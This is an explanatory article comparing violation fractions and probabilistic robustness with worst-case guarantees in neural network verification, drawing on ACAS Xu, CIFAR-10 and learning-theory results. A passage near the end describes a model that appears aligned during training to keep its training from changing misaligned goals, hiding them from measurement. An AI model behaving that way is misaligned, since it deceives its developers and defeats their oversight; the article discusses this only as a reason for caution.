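# What a small fraction of violating inputs does and does not imply about neural network safety

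## What a violation fraction measures and what a worst-case guarantee says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function maps a set of example inputs to the wanted outputs. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, steer robots and advise pilots. Training covers only a finite set of examples, but the network also produces an output for every other input, and some of those outputs are dangerous. Researchers in neural network verification try to establish, by proof or by measurement, how a trained network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

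Researchers can ask whether a region of inputs contains any input on which the network misbehaves, or what share of the region such inputs make up. A network that misbehaves on only one input in a billion may still be easy to make fail, because an attacker searches for bad inputs instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. Researchers disagree about which question safety depends on, and much of the disagreement is about what each quantity means.

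### Properties and violations

A neural network can be written as a function $f$ that takes a list of $n$ numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel values, and returns a list of $m$ numbers, such as a score for each possible action. A safety property pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard names for these conditions, precondition and postcondition. The precondition $P$ defines the region of inputs under study, and the postcondition $Q$ defines a set of outputs. $Q$ normally describes the bad outputs, the negation of what the engineer wants, so a violation is an input $x$ for which both $P(x)$ and $Q(f(x))$ hold.

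A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no violation exists or returns one. The first result is called UNSAT and the second SAT, both terms from logic, so UNSAT is the good result. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that UNSAT is a formal guarantee, while SAT leaves open whether the network breaks the property almost everywhere or only in extremely rare cases.

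The violation fraction closes that gap:

$$\text{violation fraction} = \frac{|\{x : P(x) \text{ and } Q(f(x))\}|}{|\{x : P(x)\}|}$$

The vertical bars denote a count of points when the inputs form a finite grid, and a volume when they form a continuous region, which holds infinitely many points. Corsi and colleagues note that the "number" of violations in a continuous region has to mean a portion of the input space. Many papers call the same quantity the violation rate.

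A worst-case guarantee is the statement that the region contains no violation. It has no number in it, and no probability distribution either.

### Counting the violations of a toy network

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the violation fraction on a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The output should be at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0), the first layer computes the weighted sums 5 and −1. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives 5 and 0. A final weighted sum gives an output of −5, so (1, 0) is a violation, and an ordinary verifier could return it and stop.

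With a grid step of 0.01, each of the two inputs takes 101 values, so the square holds 10,201 grid points. The network violates its property at 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. Someone who drew ten points at random should expect eight or nine violations.

The algorithm does not evaluate the points one by one. It runs a complete verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input, and then does one of the following:

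- If the box contains no violation, it contributes nothing to the count.
- If the box contains no safe input, all of it counts.
- If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it into two equal halves and starts again on each.

The two results cannot both be negative, because every input is either safe or unsafe. The recursion ends with boxes that tile the square, each wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and adding up the sizes of the unsafe ones gives the fraction. Any sound and complete verifier works for the inner step. With an incomplete one, the final fraction can be too high.

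Exact counting is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest solution-counting problems, although the proof assumes discrete inputs. In practice, it is slow because it must keep splitting boxes that straddle the border between safe and unsafe inputs. On a grid with 100 steps a side, that border crosses roughly a hundred cells in two dimensions and roughly a hundred million in five. The running times are consistent with this growth. The exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes on two-input networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, and had not finished after 24 hours on five-input networks.

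For larger cases, Marzari and colleagues therefore offer an approximate counter, CountingProVe. Each pass starts with the whole box, draws random violations in it, and cuts the box at their median along one coordinate. It keeps one of the two pieces at random, with equal probability, and repeats these steps until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. Any given violation has probability one half of surviving each cut, so after $s$ cuts, the expected value of the remaining count multiplied by $2^s$ is the true total. The counter's guarantee rests on this equality, which holds even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly.

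The method then divides this estimate by $2^{\beta}$, for a small positive $\beta$ that the user picks. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$), the reduced estimate is above the true value with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method takes the smallest estimate from $t$ independent passes as its lower bound. This bound is too high only if every pass overshot, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. Applying the same procedure to safe inputs gives an upper bound. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, each bound fails with probability at most $2^{-7}$, about 0.8%. Adding the two failure probabilities gives about 98.4% confidence for the whole interval, slightly below the 99% that the paper quotes.

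On a two-input network whose exact fraction was 55.22%, the method returned an interval of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. The exact count took 196 minutes.

### The aircraft case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test case for verifiers. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Each output is the score for one piece of advice to the pilot, such as "clear of conflict", and a lower score means better advice. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score (rank as the worst advice) when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower than one's own.

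Marzari and colleagues report that φ2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks. The exact counter ran out of time on all of these. For network 2.7, the approximate counter put the violation fraction between 2.35% and 5.22%.

A plain SAT result for network 2.7 would be consistent with a single violating input at the edge of numerical precision. The interval rules this out, since it puts the violating fraction between one input in 43 and one in 19. A tester who drew 100 inputs uniformly from the region would have about a 91% or higher chance of finding at least one violation. The fault is therefore broad enough for ordinary testing to catch, and patching one counterexample would barely reduce it. Computing the interval took 240 minutes, whereas the complete verifier α-β-CROWN found a violation in about 8 seconds.

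Every violation counts equally towards the interval, although a violation of φ2 looks more like a needless manoeuvre than a collision. The interval is also calculated as if every input in the region were equally likely, but the frequency of failures in flight depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use.

The intervals also do not support ranking the networks to pick the safest, which is one of the uses Marzari and colleagues propose for counting. Among the 34 networks, the highest lower bound is 2.35% (network 2.7) and the lowest upper bound is 2.50% (network 3.2). Every interval therefore contains the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so these results are consistent with all 34 networks having the same violation fraction. Narrower intervals might separate them.

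### From volume to probability

The violation fraction treats inputs as uniformly distributed over a region, which real inputs rarely are. The violation probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution is a violation, and it equals the violation fraction when that distribution is uniform. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, treat counting violations as the uniform case of a more general problem.

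The violation fraction can differ greatly from the violation probability, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which distribution it refers to. For example, if a network takes a single input between −4 and 4 and fails whenever it exceeds 3, the violation fraction is 12.5%. If the input follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on 0), the violation probability is only about 0.13%. If the network instead fails only when the input is within 0.05 of zero, the fraction drops to 1.25% and the probability rises to about 4%.

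The splitting idea carries over with few changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, work with Gaussian inputs, the usual model for sensor noise. When the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional terms:

$$\mathbb{P}(x \in [a_1,b_1] \times \dots \times [a_n,b_n]) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{P}(a_i \le x_i \le b_i)$$

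Their method cuts the input space into boxes and tries to prove each one wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The violation probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most one minus the total probability of the safe ones. The gap between these bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes, so the method always splits the most probable undecided box next. Boetius and colleagues compute bounds of the same kind for a wider class of distributions. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds cannot be wrong because of unlucky sampling, and Boetius and colleagues argue that high-risk uses need them.

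### Robustness around a single input

Much of the literature focuses on regions called perturbation balls. A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, such as all images that differ from a photograph by at most a small amount in every pixel. The property is that the network labels every image in the ball correctly. An adversarial example is a violation close to an input that the network handles correctly, and people usually find such examples by search.

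Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the questions researchers ask about such a ball. Three concern the worst case: whether the ball contains an adversarial example, how large it can grow before it contains one, and which input in it produces the highest loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure answer). Another is statistical: how likely a random perturbation of the input is to produce an adversarial example. Worst-case robustness guarantees that the ball contains no violation, while probabilistic robustness guarantees that the probability of a violation stays below a stated tolerance, ρ.

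Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn the tolerance into a score for a whole test set. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a random perturbation $\delta$ that keeps $x+\delta$ inside the ball, they check whether

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\,[\,f(x+\delta) = y\,] \ge 1 - \rho$$

ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of test inputs for which at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the perturbation ball gets the right label. For example, ProbAcc(0.01) = 80% means that for 80% of the test inputs, at least 99% of the ball gets the right label. Zhao compares the perturbed output with the network's own output on $x$, while Robey and colleagues compare it with the true label. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout a ball therefore counts as perfectly robust there under Zhao's definition but fails under ProbAcc.

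The guarantees can be ordered by strength. If no ball contains a violation, ProbAcc(ρ) is 100% for every ρ. If ProbAcc(ρ) is 100%, accuracy averaged over all the perturbed inputs is at least 1−ρ. Neither converse holds, as two hypothetical networks show. Network A errs on 1% of the ball around every test input. Network B errs on the entire ball around one test input in a hundred and makes no other mistakes.

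| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on perturbed inputs | 99% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | 100% | 99% |
| ProbAcc(0.001) | 0% | 99% |
| Share of balls with no violation | 0% | 99% |

The average cannot tell A from B. At a tolerance of 1% A looks marginally better, and at any stricter tolerance it collapses.

Measured networks can look a lot like A. Robey and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it with perturbations that shifted each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The network correctly labelled 94.38% of the unperturbed test images and 91.31% of randomly perturbed ones. ProbAcc was 86.35% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.20% at 0.05 and 79.17% at 0.01. Under an attack (a search guided by the network's gradients), accuracy fell to 1.25%, and true worst-case accuracy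 could be even lower because the search can miss violations. So for at least 77.9% of the test images (79.17 minus 1.25), the network classified at least 99% of the ball correctly, as measured by random sampling, but the attack still found an error in it.

Accuracy on undisturbed inputs does not quite fit the order, because worst-case robustness implies it but probabilistic robustness does not. A worst-case guarantee covers the whole ball, including the undisturbed input at its centre. A probabilistic guarantee can hold even if the network gets that input wrong, because a single point has no volume. In the same paper, a network trained on photographs of house numbers against a simple one-step attack classified 80.69% of the undisturbed images correctly and 85.55% of the perturbed ones.

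### Exactly zero and very small

In one common setting, a violation fraction ρ of zero means there are no violations, so worst-case robustness is the end point of a scale on which ρ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and so on down to zero. This does not hold in every setting.

Suppose that the region is a box with some width in every direction, that $f$ is continuous, and that a violation is an input with $g(x) < 0$, where $g$ is a continuous safety margin computed from the network's output. Boetius and colleagues define undesirable outputs by a strict inequality of this kind. If $x_0$ is a violation, then $g$ is also negative on a small neighbourhood of $x_0$, because $g$ is continuous. The part of that neighbourhood inside the box has positive volume, even when $x_0$ is at a corner. A single violation therefore makes the violation fraction positive, so a fraction of exactly zero means that the box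 contains no violations.

The argument also shows that a single violation may guarantee only a tiny violation fraction. Suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ when every coordinate moves by at most 1 (a Lipschitz condition, which many common network designs satisfy). Then every input whose coordinates all lie within $m/L$ of those of $x_0$ is also a violation. In a box with sides of length 1, and with $m/L$ no larger than 1, this guarantees a violation fraction of at least $(m/L)^n$. For $m/L = 0.01$, this bound is one in ten billion for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and $10^{-6144}$ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The true fraction may be far larger, but the argument doesn't guarantee it, and no feasible amount of random testing would detect a fraction of $10^{-6144}$.

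Each of the conditions does some work:

- The inequality has to be strict. A small ReLU network can compute the distance between its input and 0.5. If the property forbids outputs of 0 or less, the input 0.5 is a violation and the only one, and its volume is zero. Ties between two scores in a classifier raise the same problem.
- The distribution has to reach every part of the box. A violation probability of zero excludes nothing in places where the distribution puts no inputs.
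- Zero on a grid covers only the points of the grid. Marzari and colleagues defend discrete inputs on the ground that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers anyway, which is fair for a grid at full machine precision. Their ACAS Xu experiments used a step of 0.001.

Robey and colleagues' definitions reflect the difference between having no violating inputs and having violating inputs with total probability zero. For a general loss, they use the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. As ρ shrinks to zero, this number rises to the essential supremum, a maximum that ignores sets of probability zero and so can be lower than the true maximum.

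A small violation fraction does not guarantee that every input is safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) reports an example. For one small network, a randomised method returned 252 boxes of inputs, with a probabilistic guarantee that each box was at least 99.5% safe. An exact counter then checked every box and found no violations in 250 of them. The other two contained some violations, but no more than the 0.5% that the guarantee allowed.

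Approximate methods also cannot confirm that a violation fraction is zero when it is. ACAS Xu property φ3 holds on all 45 networks, so its violation fraction is zero on each of them. For five of these networks, Marzari and colleagues report intervals that start at 0% and end between 2.26% and 2.88%. The method of Li and colleagues stops once the undecided boxes hold less than a chosen amount of probability, and it can start from a bounded region that omits a small part of the Gaussian's tails. A violation could lie in the undecided boxes or the omitted tails.

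In one table, Marzari and colleagues list network 3.3 among the 34 networks that violate φ2, with an interval from 0% to 2.54%. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report that α-β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that network 3.3 has no violation of φ2. One of the two entries must be wrong, and the interval doesn't show which because it is consistent with both.

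## The case for judging a network by its violation probability

A single violating input is enough to break a worst-case guarantee, however unlikely that input is. Researchers who prefer to judge a network by its violation probability think the worst-case standard is wrong for most uses, because most inputs come from cameras, scanners and other instruments rather than from someone trying to cause a failure. They also argue that meeting the worst-case standard lowers accuracy and requires more training data.

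### Inputs that nobody chose

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, observe that real inputs follow some probability distribution, and that in many settings no adversary controls it. They argue that engineers may reasonably accept a network's failure on an input that this distribution almost never produces. Requiring correct behaviour on every input in a perturbation ball makes sense against an attacker, but they consider it too strong when there is none.

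Mangal and colleagues also consider local robustness too weak, because it covers only the balls around chosen inputs, which are usually picked ad hoc. A stronger requirement is that any two inputs within a distance $r$ of each other get the same output. They expect most real networks to violate this requirement, but if the input space has no gaps, every classifier that uses more than one label violates it. A picture of a cat can then be turned into a picture of a dog through a series of steps shorter than $r$, and if no step may change the label, the cat and the dog must get the same label.

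Their replacement draws two inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the input distribution $D$ and requires

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x' \sim D}\big(\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le r\big) \ge 1 - \rho$$

When the two inputs are close, the outputs should differ by at most $k$ times as much as the inputs do, with probability at least $1-\rho$. The outputs are scores, which can change gradually between cat and dog. The definition covers the whole input space, but pairs that rarely occur hardly affect the probability. If nobody knows the real distribution, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one, although the guarantee then applies to the standard distribution rather than the real one. They had not finished implementing their checking algorithm, so the paper contains no measurements of real networks.

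In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021) give the example of a self-driving car with imperfect sensors. They argue that the chance of meeting a bad input needs to be low enough, and that guaranteeing no such input exists is usually neither feasible nor necessary.

Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security, where someone is trying to cause a failure. For safety, he considers it enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, which need not be zero. Engineers already rate many critical systems this way, judging a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system by its probability of failure per demand and flight control software by its failures per unit of time. They can use a violation probability in such calculations, but not the mere fact that a violation exists. Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its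 backups and human supervisors, and that there is not yet a rigorous way to calculate the system's risk from the network's violation probability.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the remaining risks as "more realistic to manage in practice". This claim is about practicality, and neither they nor Zhao show that violations are impossible to remove. Small networks sometimes have no violations of a given property. For example, verifiers have proved that many of the ACAS Xu networks satisfy property φ3.

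### What a number adds to a verdict

In 2019, Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that a random perturbation changes a network's prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that this probability indicates how likely a violation is to occur, which a SAT result alone does not. An engineer can use that information to decide whether to repair a network, add a backup or leave it alone.

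Wang and colleagues also argue that a worst-case score can favour the more dangerous network. They imagine choosing a network to diagnose disease from medical images that contain random scanner noise. One network withstands every perturbation of 80% of the test images but often misclassifies the other 20% when they are noisy. Another is correct on 95% of noisy images but withstands every perturbation of far fewer test images. The worst-case score favours the first network, but Wang and colleagues prefer the second.

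Their preference depends on how often noise fools the first network on the weak images. If $p$ is the share of noisy versions of those images that fool it, its overall accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2(1-p)$, which is below 95% only if $p$ is above 25%. If $p$ were 10%, the first network would be better on both measures.

### From a worst-case bound to a probabilistic certificate

Probabilistic guarantees can also cover larger perturbations than worst-case guarantees. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how to derive a probabilistic guarantee from an existing worst-case method with almost no extra computation.

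Take an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly, and let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of one rival label. The rival cannot win while $g(x)$ is positive. Because $g$ is too complicated to analyse directly, worst-case methods compute a linear function that never exceeds it anywhere in the ball:

$$a \cdot x + c \le g(x)$$

This linear function has some value $b$ at the undisturbed image. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by that amount in its most harmful direction. This lowers the function by $\varepsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $b > \varepsilon\|a\|_1$, no perturbation in the ball can make the rival win.

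Random noise does less damage, because some pixels move in harmful directions while others move in helpful ones. Weng and colleagues assume that the noise in each pixel is independent of the others, symmetric around zero and no larger than $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean, then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(g(X) > 0) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{b^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\right)$$

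for positive $b$, where $\|a\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. A probability of 99.99% requires $b$ to be at least about $4.3\,\varepsilon\|a\|_2$. For the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $\|a\|_1$ can be as large as $28\,\|a\|_2$. The probabilistic requirement is then about 6.5 times easier to meet. If a few pixels carry nearly all the weight, it is no easier.

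The measured gains are smaller. Weng and colleagues searched for the largest $\varepsilon$ that each method could certify, averaged over ten test images. With the tighter of two ways to compute the linear bounds, they obtained:

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% probability | Gain | 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% | 0.01295 |
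| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 0.00210 |

With the looser bounds, the gain on both CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%.

The last column suggests why the larger networks gain so little. Cutting the required probability from 99.99% to 5% barely increases the certified perturbation, so violations probably don't limit it. The linear function has to stay below $g$ across the entire ball, so it falls as the ball grows. Eventually it is near zero even at the undisturbed image, where the network's actual margin has not changed. The true violation probability could therefore be tiny well beyond the certified perturbation without PROVEN being able to prove it.

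The theorem behind the certificates covers one rival label at a time, and adding up the failure probabilities for all nine rivals lowers the guarantee to 99.91%. The certificates also assume that noise is independent across pixels. That is a fair model of electronic noise in a sensor, but not of a change in lighting, which changes many pixels together.

Weng and colleagues also consider Gaussian noise, which can leave the ball in which the linear bounds hold. They limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of $\varepsilon$ so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that percentage is correct only for a single pixel. For 784 independent pixels with the maximum standard deviation, the chance that all of them stay inside is only about 12%, so the Gaussian figures need a correction that the paper does not make.

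### The accuracy cost of excluding every violation

Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to tolerate a few violations. They analyse a classification problem simple enough to solve almost exactly. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The two classes follow bell curves centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A perturbation can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\|\mu\|$, and random perturbations are uniform over that ball. The classifier has to be linear, so its boundary is flat.

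The argument is easiest to follow when the two classes are equally common. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

1. The best boundary lies halfway between the two centres. An input falls on the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-\|\mu\|)$, and no classifier can do better.
2. Worst-case robustness also requires the input to be at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. The share of inputs that fail rises to $\Phi(-(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon))$.
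3. Probabilistic robustness lets a share ρ of the ball cross the boundary. The part that crosses is a cap, like a slice off the side of an orange. The input therefore needs to be only $v_\rho$ from the boundary, where $v_\rho$ is the distance at which the cap holds exactly a share ρ of the ball. The failing share is $\Phi(-(\|\mu\|-v_\rho))$.
4. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and a random point there is typically only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ from the centre along any one direction. This gives

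$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

For fixed $\|\mu\|$, $\varepsilon$ and any fixed ρ above zero, up to one half, the gap between the failing share in step 3 and the unavoidable error in step 1 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. At ρ = 0, the gap is the one in step 2, which does not shrink. Robey and colleagues find the same pattern in linear regression.

For example, let $\|\mu\| = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The unavoidable error is 2.3%. The failing share is 2.5% at a tolerance of 1%, 2.8% at a tolerance of one in a million, and 15.9% in the worst case. Robey and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that worst-case methods overcompensate for rare events.

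The 15.9% counts inputs that are misclassified or too close to the boundary to be safe, so the gap is not the same as a loss of ordinary accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the same boundary is optimal at every tolerance, so optimizing for robustness does not reduce accuracy on undisturbed inputs. When one class is more common, the best boundary moves with the tolerance, which reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

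One objection is that the penalty vanishes because the requirement excludes very little. In the example, a tolerance of 1% requires an input to be at least 0.042 from the boundary, but an attacker can move it by 1. About 13% of all inputs pass the probabilistic test even though an attacker can move them across the boundary. A stricter tolerance hardly helps. Less than $10^{-191}$ of the ball's volume lies more than half a radius from the centre in a given direction, so the tolerance ρ would have to be smaller than that to enforce even half of the worst-case distance.

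Supporters of the probabilistic view can accept all of this and reply that, if perturbations really are random, a tolerance of 1% requires a distance of only 0.042, so insisting on 1 wastes effort on events that will not happen. This reply is good when noise spreads evenly over all directions, as it does in the model. But if the disturbance moves inputs only along the line between the two centres, uniformly up to $\varepsilon$ each way, a tolerance of 1% requires a distance of $0.98\,\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions. Almost all of the reduction in distance disappears, even though there is still no attacker. The reduction therefore depends on the shape of the noise as well as on the absence of an attacker, and disturbances such as fog or a tilted camera may not spread evenly over all directions.

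### The data needed to learn

Robey and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of classifiers, learning with a positive tolerance needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, while worst-case learning needs more.

To build such a class, the proof fixes a small threshold $\rho_0$ and chooses about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ points, far enough apart that their perturbation balls do not overlap. Call the number of points $m$. Each classifier corresponds to a string of $m$ binary digits, one per ball. It outputs 1 everywhere except on a tiny patch inside each ball whose digit is 1, where it outputs 0. Different classifiers use different patches, and the patches are so small that each classifier's resulting errors cover at most a fraction $\rho_0$ of any ball.

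Suppose the correct label is 1 at all $m$ points. Under the worst-case standard, a single patch makes a classifier fail at a point, so the strings produce every possible pattern of passes and failures over the $m$ points. A standard theorem of learning theory then implies that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $m$. At any tolerance from $\rho_0$ to $1-\rho_0$, the patches are too small to affect whether a classifier passes, and a constant number of examples is enough.

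The difference is modest in this construction, where $m$ is 8 for $\rho_0$ = 1% and 21 for $\rho_0$ = one in a million. Robey and colleagues also cite *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, a 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues, for the stronger claim that worst-case learning can be impossible with any finite amount of data. That impossibility applies to methods that must choose a classifier from the given class, but methods that may go outside it can succeed.

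The objection to the accuracy result applies more strongly here. At a tolerance of $\rho_0$ or above, every classifier in the constructed class gets the same score, so there is no difference in score to detect from the data. A classifier with a flaw near each of the $m$ points scores as well as one with no flaws. The theorem also shows only that such classes exist, so the networks people actually train may not behave this way.

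Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their accuracy on training images with their accuracy on new ones. A network trained against an attack withstood that attack on 67.3% of the training images but only 40.1% of the new ones, a drop of 27.2 percentage points. Accuracy on undisturbed or randomly perturbed images never dropped by more than 9 points, whichever training method they used. Their theory also suggests, though less firmly, that the drop is larger for attacks than for random noise. For random noise, they derive an upper limit on the drop that grows with the logarithm of the network's width. For attacks, they derive only a lower limit on a related measure of complexity. This limit grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and they acknowledge that it does not directly bound the drop.

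The same experiment is a real but milder version of the medical example. On new images with random noise of roughly 8/255 per pixel, a network trained on noisy images was right 92.4% of the time. The network trained against the attack was right 88.1% of the time and took about six times as long to train. Under the attack, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues later compared 229 trained networks and found that training against attacks usually improves probabilistic robustness too, but not vice versa.

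Wang and colleagues offer their framework as a complementary measure for uses in which perturbations arise at random, and describe it as "not a replacement for adversarial risk". By their figures, the noise-trained network would make about a third fewer errors than its rival on images with random noise, but would fail on nearly every image that an attacker could alter.

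## The case for requiring that no violation exists

Wang and colleagues' noise-trained network performed well on images with random noise but failed on nearly every image altered by an attacker. Its safety therefore depends on where its inputs come from, and researchers who want no violations at all usually argue from the possibility of an attacker. Two of their other arguments don't require an attacker. Some failures may be too serious to risk at any rate that testing could confirm, and a proof that a region contains no violation holds for any distribution of inputs.

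### When an attacker picks the input

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, doubt that statistical measures of robustness suit safety-critical uses. They write that such uses typically require a worst-case analysis, and that adversarial examples often make up a negligible share of the input space. If so, a vulnerable network and a robust one can both have a violation fraction close to zero, so a small measured fraction does little to tell them apart.

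Let $V$ be the set of violations in a region. When nobody chooses the inputs, they follow some distribution $D$, and the network fails with probability $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}(x \in V)$. An attacker gets to choose $D$, and can put all of its probability on a single violation. Under the attacker's best choice, the failure probability is

$$\max_{D}\ \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}(x \in V) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V \text{ contains any input} \\ 0 & \text{if } V \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

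The size of $V$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If retraining removes 99.9% of the violations, failures on uniformly random inputs become a thousand times rarer, but this number is still 1.

Someone who has found one violating input can also submit it repeatedly or share it, because an ordinary network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. This remains possible at least until the developers notice and change the network.

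The formula assumes that an attacker finds a violation whenever one exists, which is an empirical claim. This is a good approximation for ordinary image classifiers, such as Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which an attack fooled on nearly every test image. It may be a poor one for a network whose only violation provides no signal to guide a search. But a defender who relies on a violation being hard to find has to argue that no future attacker will find what today's tools miss, and a failed attack shows only that one search failed. A proof that no violation exists makes that argument unnecessary.

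### Failures too costly for any measurable rate

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, describes the situations in which performing well on average is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. In such a situation, a system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but the losses are small before its developers retrain it on the new data.

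His formal version compares the system with one that acts as intended at every step. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is for the shortfall to be at most on the order of

$$\Delta\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Suppose that each decision is worth at most 1 unit and that $k$ is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, a tenth of the total. Over a hundred million decisions it is at most 1%. Now suppose that one bad decision among the first million can destroy everything. Then $\Delta$ is a million, the bound is 100 billion units, and it guarantees nothing because only a million were at stake. Christiano notes that a bound of this kind is proven only for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, and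 he defends the extension to them on heuristic grounds.

In high-stakes situations, retraining a network after it fails is too late to prevent the damage. DeepMind (2019) gives a similar reason for looking for rare failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It argues that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable because a single mistake may have large consequences. Its researchers tried to build an adversary that finds the worst inputs before anyone deploys the agent.

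Taken literally, this argument would rule out air travel, which is allowed a very small but nonzero failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* cites a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight, excluding software faults. That is about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation. The argument is more convincing as a claim about evidence. An acceptable failure rate may well exist, but if it is far too low for testing to confirm, proving that no violation exists may be easier than measuring the rate.

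Some people who worry about catastrophic failures still want to work with a probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC hopes to get the estimate by analysing the mechanisms inside the model, so it would not have to wait for a catastrophe to turn up in a random sample.

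Christiano separates benign failures, in which a system performs poorly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. The argument for worst-case guarantees therefore supports requiring them for a few properties that describe disasters, but gives little reason to require that a photo classifier never mislabel an image.

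Malign failures give a further reason to distrust low measured violation rates. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raises the possibility that a model learns to appear aligned during training so that training does not change its goals. Developers would then measure a low violation rate because the model was hiding its misaligned goals.

### A guarantee for every distribution

A region contains no violation if and only if the violation probability is zero under every distribution on that region. A proof that no violation exists therefore covers any inputs the system receives, as long as those inputs stay inside the region. A measured violation fraction depends on the distribution used to sample the inputs, and in high dimensions even a slight change of distribution can make the measurement useless.

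Suppose that a network has a violation fraction of one in a trillion over the box of all possible CIFAR-10 images, each consisting of 3,072 numbers, and that the camera in use never produces values in the top 1% of the range for any of these numbers. The camera's images then lie in a smaller box with $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, of the original volume. The violations take up about 26 times as much volume as this smaller box, so they could cover all of it, and the network could fail on every image the camera takes. Real violations are very unlikely to be arranged like this, but the violation fraction alone does not rule it out, whereas a proof that the full box contains no violations would.

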